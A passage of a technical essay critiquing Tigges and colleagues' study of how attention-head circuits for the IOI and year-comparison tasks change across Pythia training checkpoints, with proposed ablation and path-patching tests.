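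The runs that change only the data order are particularly useful because their heads start with the same weights and can be matched by label. If L8H9 became the main suppressing head in all three, its starting weights would largely determine its role. If a different head took that role in each run, the order of the text would matter more, and it would be less surprising if continued training on new text moved the function to another head.

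### Why performance stays level

Steady performance while one head replaces another has three main explanations. Self-repair may compensate for the first head's lost contribution. Training may gradually move the function from one head to the other by changing their weights. Or the scores may exaggerate a small change in the model.

Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair contributes, but they leave the exact mechanism to later work. Some self-repair does occur in Pythia-160M. The workshop version notes that two harmful heads in the fully trained model, L9H1 and L9H5, reduce the correct name's lead by less when researchers ablate the name-movers. Both heads are in layer 9, so they can respond to the two name-movers in layer 8 but not to L9H4 or L10H7.

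However, self-repair can't explain why L11H0's succession score rises, because the score is computed from the model's weights, which self-repair leaves unchanged. If L5H9 faded and L11H0 only responded more strongly on each prompt, L11H0's score would stay the same. The rise therefore favours gradual redistribution as the explanation for this pair. The weights that changed may not be L11H0's own, since the score also depends on the embeddings, the first MLP and the matrix that produces the logits.

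Self-repair could also help one head replace another during training. When L5H9 weakens a little, later components may immediately compensate for most of the change, so the model's prediction error barely rises. Training would then do little to restore L5H9, and another head could take over. Self-repair would allow this handover, but further training would complete it. This is a guess, and comparing model sizes doesn't settle it. Larger Pythia models recover less from damage on IOI, yet their performance is just as steady, which suggests that steady performance doesn't depend heavily on repair. But if their heads are replaced less often, they also have less to repair.

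Noise could easily explain why weak connections enter and leave a circuit between neighbouring checkpoints. It less easily explains a lasting loss such as L4H6's, which persists from 30 billion tokens to the end of training, although the top-five rule could still make a gradual loss look sudden.

Researchers could help separate the explanations by removing L5H9 at one checkpoint before the handover and one after it, and measuring the year score each time. They would then repeat the test while holding all later components at the outputs they produce with the head intact, so that none could compensate.

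| Explanation | L5H9 removed before the handover | Same, later components held fixed | L5H9 removed after the handover, later components held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual redistribution | score falls | score falls | little effect |
| Self-repair | little effect | score falls | little effect |
| Misleading scores | score may fall | score falls | score falls about as much as before |
| L5H9 never mattered | little effect | little effect | little effect |

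The table includes the last row because a high succession score doesn't show that the year task depends on the head. That result would be the least interesting, since performance would then need no explanation. Removing L11H0 at the same two checkpoints would complete the test. If L11H0 took over, removing it should lower the score on the year task more after the handover than before.

Part of this work may already have been done for name-movers. Tigges and colleagues ablated heads on IOI at each checkpoint they analysed to decide which belonged to the circuit, but they report the results for groups of heads. The individual results for L4H6 just before and after 30 billion tokens would show whether the model lost anything when that head stopped copying names.

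Ablation shows which heads the model depends on at each point in training, but not whether L11H0 became a successor head because L5H9 lost that role. To test that, researchers could resume training from a checkpoint before the handover and freeze L5H9's weights. If L11H0 still became a successor head, the change in L5H9 would not be the cause.

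## Whether the algorithm stays the same when its heads change

When a model's heads change roles, the model may still reach its answer by the same steps or by different ones. Tigges and colleagues investigated this on IOI because researchers understand that task's circuit best. They identified the steps the model uses at the end of training, devised a measurement for each, and repeated the measurements at earlier checkpoints.

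### Three steps and a ratio for each

In the detection step, induction and duplicate-token heads identify John as the repeated name. In the steering step, S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name-movers' attention to John. In the answer step, the name-movers and the copy-suppression heads change the logits of the two names.

Each step has a receiver, which is the part of the model that the heads in that step act on. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to change the signal from each head to the receiver, and recorded how far the logit difference moved. They then calculated

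ratio = total effect of the heads with the expected function ÷ total effect of all heads

| Step | Receiver | Heads that count | How a head qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | logits | name-mover and copy-suppression heads | copy score or copy-suppression score above 10% |
| Steering | name-movers | S-inhibition heads | removing its information about where the repeated name stands lowers the logit difference and shifts the name-movers' attention from Mary to John |
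| Detection | S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads | above-average induction or duplicate-token score, confirmed by inspecting its attention |

For example, suppose three S-inhibition heads change the logit difference by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 through the name-movers, and all other heads together change it by 0.8. The steering ratio is 2.2 ÷ 3.0, or 73%.

Tigges and colleagues chose the heads again at each checkpoint, so the ratio stays level if a new head takes over a function from an old one. They also patched every attention head, not only those in the circuits found by their gradient-based search, so errors in that search do not affect the result.

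The main text of the later version suggests that the formula ablates the chosen heads as a group, while the appendices of both versions describe adding up the absolute effects of single heads. The two methods can give different results when heads back each other up. If removing either of two heads alone changes the logit difference by 0.2 but removing both changes it by 2.0, the sum is 0.4 and the group effect is 2.0. The appendices describe the procedure in more detail, so the published ratios probably use sums.

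### The ratios stay level

Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of Pythia-410M, 1.4B and 2.8B. They left out Pythia-70M, which never learns the task, and the two largest models.

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the answer step. None of the three ratios shifted dramatically in any model when heads changed function.

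Tigges and colleagues argue that the ratio for that step would have dropped if heads of an unknown kind had taken over part of the work. This is right when the takeover is large. For example, if known heads supply 75 of 100 units of effect at the answer step and an unclassified head takes over 30 of those 75, the ratio falls from 75% to 45%, which would be easy to see.

They concede that the thresholds for classifying heads can be arbitrary, but reasonably argue that using the same thresholds at every checkpoint makes the checkpoints comparable. A fixed threshold can still lower the ratio when a head that has hardly changed falls just below it. This is not a serious problem here, because the ratios stayed level.

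It is harder to judge whether the ratios are high, because Tigges and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. This matters most for the detection step, where a head needs only an above-average score on one of two tests. A ratio of 50% would be unimpressive if the scores were spread symmetrically and the two tests were unrelated, because three-quarters of all heads would pass. The same ratio would mean much more if most heads scored near zero and a few scored high, as is common for induction, because only those few would pass.

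Noise could also lower the ratio in larger models, because absolute effects can't cancel and every head adds something to the denominator. Suppose the known heads contribute 3 logits in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and noise adds 0.001 to the denominator for every head. The ratio would be 95% with 144 heads and 75% with 1,024. So high ratios in the larger models are slightly stronger evidence than they appear, and a somewhat lower ratio would not show that a larger model works differently.

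### What a level ratio can hide

The answer-step ratio combines name-mover and copy-suppression heads, so it can't be used to detect a shift from one kind to the other. It also doesn't distinguish effects that help from effects that hurt. The invented checkpoints below all have the same ratio.

| Checkpoint | Name-movers | Copy-suppression heads | Unclassified heads | Ratio | Sum with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
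| A | +50 | +25 | +25 | 75% | 100 |
| B | +25 | +50 | +25 | 75% | 100 |
| C | +50 | −25 | +25 | 75% | 50 |

At checkpoint A, the model prefers Mary mostly because it copies her name, and at checkpoint B mostly because it suppresses John. The logit difference is the same at both, so the change doesn't show up in the ratio or in the model's performance. At checkpoint C, the suppression heads have gone from helping to hurting. This would lower performance unless something else made up for it, but it would not lower the ratio.

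A gradual shift of this kind is plausible. In Pythia-160M, the suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin followed lowers John's logit by about a third more at the end of training than at step 5,000. The name-movers may have strengthened in proportion, but the ratio isn't enough to establish this.

The steering ratio does not fill this gap, because it measures which heads influence the name-movers, not how much the name-movers affect the answer. If that effect halved, the effects of all heads that act through the name-movers would halve too. In the earlier example, the ratio would become 1.1 ÷ 1.5, which is still 73%.

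The detection step has the same weakness, because it pools induction and duplicate-token heads. The ratios also leave out two parts of the circuit. One is the connection from the previous-token head (L2H6 in Pythia-160M) to the induction heads, although the diagram of the finished circuit includes it. The other is the MLPs, because the appendices compare heads only with other heads. If an MLP took over some of the steering, the ratio would not change as long as the heads kept their relative shares.

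The plots show a ratio of absolute effects, and at checkpoint C a head that lowers performance raises that ratio. The ratio therefore doesn't measure the share of IOI performance that these heads explain, although Tigges and colleagues caption the plots that way.

Several claims hold despite these problems. During the period tested, the known kinds of head supplied most of the attention heads' direct effect on the answer. S-inhibition heads remained a major influence on the name-movers, and induction or duplicate-token heads remained a major influence on the S-inhibition heads. No unknown kind of head took over a step. The ratios do not support the stronger claims that copying and suppression kept the same balance, or that suppression kept acting in the same direction. Tigges and colleagues could test these claims just by plotting the signed effects of copying and suppression heads separately,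 since they had to measure each head's effect to calculate the ratio.

The algorithm could change even where the claims still hold. If S-inhibition heads account for 55% of the effect on the name-movers, heads of other kinds account for the other 45%, and one of these unexplained influences could replace another without changing the ratio.

### The test begins after the circuit has formed

Tigges and colleagues applied the ratios only to checkpoints where every type of component was present. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models prefer the repeated name for a short period early in training. The two results do not conflict because they describe different periods.

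The gap between the periods may be wide. The plots of the ratios in the workshop version begin between 20 and 30 billion tokens, or 7% to 10% of the way through training, but name-mover and copy-suppression heads appear by about 8 billion. Either another type of head took longer to appear, or the plots omit the earliest checkpoints tested.

The test also covers fewer of the known changes of head because it starts late. The name-mover L4H6 in Pythia-160M stops copying names at about 30 billion tokens, near the left edge of the plots, which leaves little earlier data to compare. The other well-documented change, between two successor heads, concerns the year task.

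Absolute values hide a change of direction, so starting earlier would not be enough to reveal the early preference for John. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the signal at the second "John" with random vectors, the logit difference of Pythia-160M rose by 0.92 at its low point and fell by 4.13 at the end of training. Without their signs, these figures would suggest that the signal's effect had grown more than fourfold, when it had reversed. Absolute values would also hide a name-mover's change from copying John to copying Mary at the answer step. The steering test is less prone to this error because a head qualifies only if removing its positional information makes the answer worse.

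Tigges and colleagues suggest that an analysis at one point in training may give insight into both earlier and later phases. This can apply to earlier phases only as far back as when the circuit formed.

### Whether Pythia-160M has the same algorithm as larger models

The ratios from Pythia-160M are also high in the larger models, but only the larger circuits use duplicate-token heads to detect the repetition. Tigges and colleagues regard this difference as small and the circuits as broadly similar.

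Whether the difference is small depends on what makes two circuits the same. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott points out that it is unclear what it means to find one circuit in several models, and asks what properties should define the circuit. If the algorithm is "detect the repeated name, avoid it, output the other", all four models run it. If the algorithm includes the method of detection, Pythia-160M differs from the rest. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", whereas induction heads attend to the word *after* it.

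These two methods should fail under different disruptions. Disrupting the word after the first "John" should cut off the induction heads but not the duplicate-token heads. Dahiya and Blondin did this in Pythia-160M, as a control for a different experiment. They replaced the signal at that word with random vectors across layers 3 to 5, after the previous-token head in layer 2 has written to it. At the end of training, this lowered the average logit difference from 3.79 to −0.66, a slightly larger drop than when they disrupted the second "John".

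A model that detects repetition only through its induction heads would be expected to show a large loss. But random vectors can also do general damage, and the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 0.82 at the model's low point, when disrupting the second "John" helped. Repeating the experiment in Pythia-410M would help test the first explanation, because that model should lose a smaller part of its logit difference if its duplicate-token heads provide a second way to detect repetition.

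### Simple tasks and one family of models

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and say this limits their conclusions. They consider it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends. IOI allows relatively few strategies because the prompt contains only two names and one of them is wrong. A task with several workable strategies would give later training more chances to replace one with another.

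Their second limit is that all the models are from the Pythia family and share a design and training setup. Tigges and colleagues say this is partly because they lacked comparable model families with saved checkpoints. They left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. Dahiya and Blondin have since used OLMo and two models with GPT-2 Small's design, but they studied how the role of the repeated name reverses and did not calculate the three ratios. The evidence for a stable algorithm therefore still comes only from Pythia.

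Tigges and colleagues name a further limit in the workshop version. People fine-tune open models (train them further on narrower data) more often than they continue the original training, and fine-tuning might change mechanisms in other ways. The workshop version cites small-scale work by Prakash and colleagues (2024) which suggests that it does not. The later version drops this limit and says in a footnote that changes during the original training may help explain changes in circuits more generally. Neither version tests a fine-tuned model.

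### No one has run the test on the year task

Tigges and colleagues hope others will check their findings on different circuits. The year comparison is an obvious candidate, since they had already searched for its circuit at every checkpoint in five models. But the appendix that was meant to analyse the year circuit covers only IOI in both the workshop and later versions.

Tigges and colleagues state generally that the algorithm stays the same when its heads change, but their evidence for this comes from one of their four tasks. For the year task, they show only that scores stay level and that induction and successor heads appear in the circuits. Neither finding establishes how the model compares years. A model that always answered 99 would get the highest possible probability difference without using the start year.

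Dahiya and Blondin's experiments provide a small part of the missing evidence by confirming that the finished models depend on the start year, but they do not trace how that information moves through the models.

### What a test for the year comparison would measure

In GPT-2 Small, attention heads bring the start year to the final position, and MLPs then raise the probability of later years. A test of whether this algorithm persists in Pythia would have to measure both parts at each checkpoint.

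For the first part, researchers could adapt the steering ratio, with the MLPs as receivers. They would path patch every head that feeds the MLPs and calculate what share of the total effect comes from heads that carry the start year. As on IOI, they would choose the heads afresh each time. The patching could follow Hanna and colleagues, who tested which components act through MLP 10 by patching both its direct route to the logits and its route through MLP 11, because patching only one would have missed part of its contribution.

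The heads that carry the start year are harder to identify in Pythia than in GPT-2 Small, where the logit lens picks them out easily. Pythia's input and output matrices are separate, so a head could pass on the year in a form that barely shows up when projected through the output matrix. A safer test would be to replace a head's output with its output on a prompt with a later start year and see whether the model's cut-off also moves later.

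Training a classifier to read the start year from the MLPs' input would not be enough to show that the MLPs use the year, because it might be present in a form they don't use.

The second part is whether the MLPs still raise all later years. This can't be tested by taking one start year and subtracting an MLP's average effect on the other endings from its average effect on the later ones, because an MLP that raises large numbers regardless of the start year would also score above zero. Suppose an MLP adds 1 to the logit of every ending above 60, whatever the start year. For a war that began in 1732, it raises 39 of the 67 later endings and none of the others, so it scores 0.58. Its score is positive for every other start year as well, although it never compares the endings with the start year.

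It would be better to hold the ending fixed and vary the start year:

comparison score for an ending = average effect on it when the start year is earlier − average effect on it when the start year is the same or later

An MLP that compares years raises the logit for 62 when the war began in 1732 but not when it began in 1790. The table applies both measures to five invented MLPs, using start years from 02 to 98. Each MLP adds 1 to the logits it raises.

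| Endings the MLP raises | Obvious measure, start year 32 | Comparison score for the ending 62 |
|---|---|---|
| every later year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the next 50 years | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| everything above 60, whatever the start year | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| only the next year | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| only the start year itself | −0.03 | −0.03 |

In GPT-2 Small, where researchers discovered the mechanism, MLPs 9 and 10 roughly follow the first pattern, and MLP 11 the second. MLP 11 would therefore fail a rule that each MLP must promote every later year. MLP 8 would also fail, because its output forms a diagonal in the grid of start years and endings and shows no general preference for later years. It still matters because it feeds the other MLPs.

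The score should therefore apply to the MLPs' combined output. Goodfire's breakdown of GPT-2 Small into learned features also supports this. One influential feature mostly raises endings above 39, but it also raises some around 04 and 12, lowers some around 72 and 80, and has no effect for certain start years. Features like this could change a lot during training while their sum still favoured later years.

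A final check would combine the two parts. Researchers would take the signal that the heads send to the MLPs when the prompt gives 1760 as the war's start year, and insert it into the model's run on the 1732 prompt. If the algorithm is intact, the model should stop favouring 33 to 60 but still favour 61 and above. They could also repeat the whole-circuit test from GPT-2 Small, in which only the circuit's paths receive the true prompt. When Hanna and colleagues tried this with other circuits of similar size and location, performance was very low unless at least one path from the start year through the original heads and MLPs remained. Performance improved with each additional component from the original circuit, most of all with the MLPs.

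The test should record whether each effect is positive or negative. It could then start at step 1,000, when the start year still pushes the models towards wrong answers, and show when the start year's role reverses. The amount of computation should be manageable for Pythia-160M, since Tigges and colleagues already ran path patching on IOI at all of that model's checkpoints after the circuit formed.

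If the model's score and the MLPs' comparison score both stayed level while the heads changed, the year algorithm would have stayed the same. Something else would be producing the later years if the MLPs' score fell while the model's held. One candidate in Pythia-160M is L11H0, the successor head in the last layer that grows stronger late in training. Its output goes straight to the logits, bypassing the MLPs that compare years, so the model could in principle shift from comparing years towards counting up by one without the published curves showing it.
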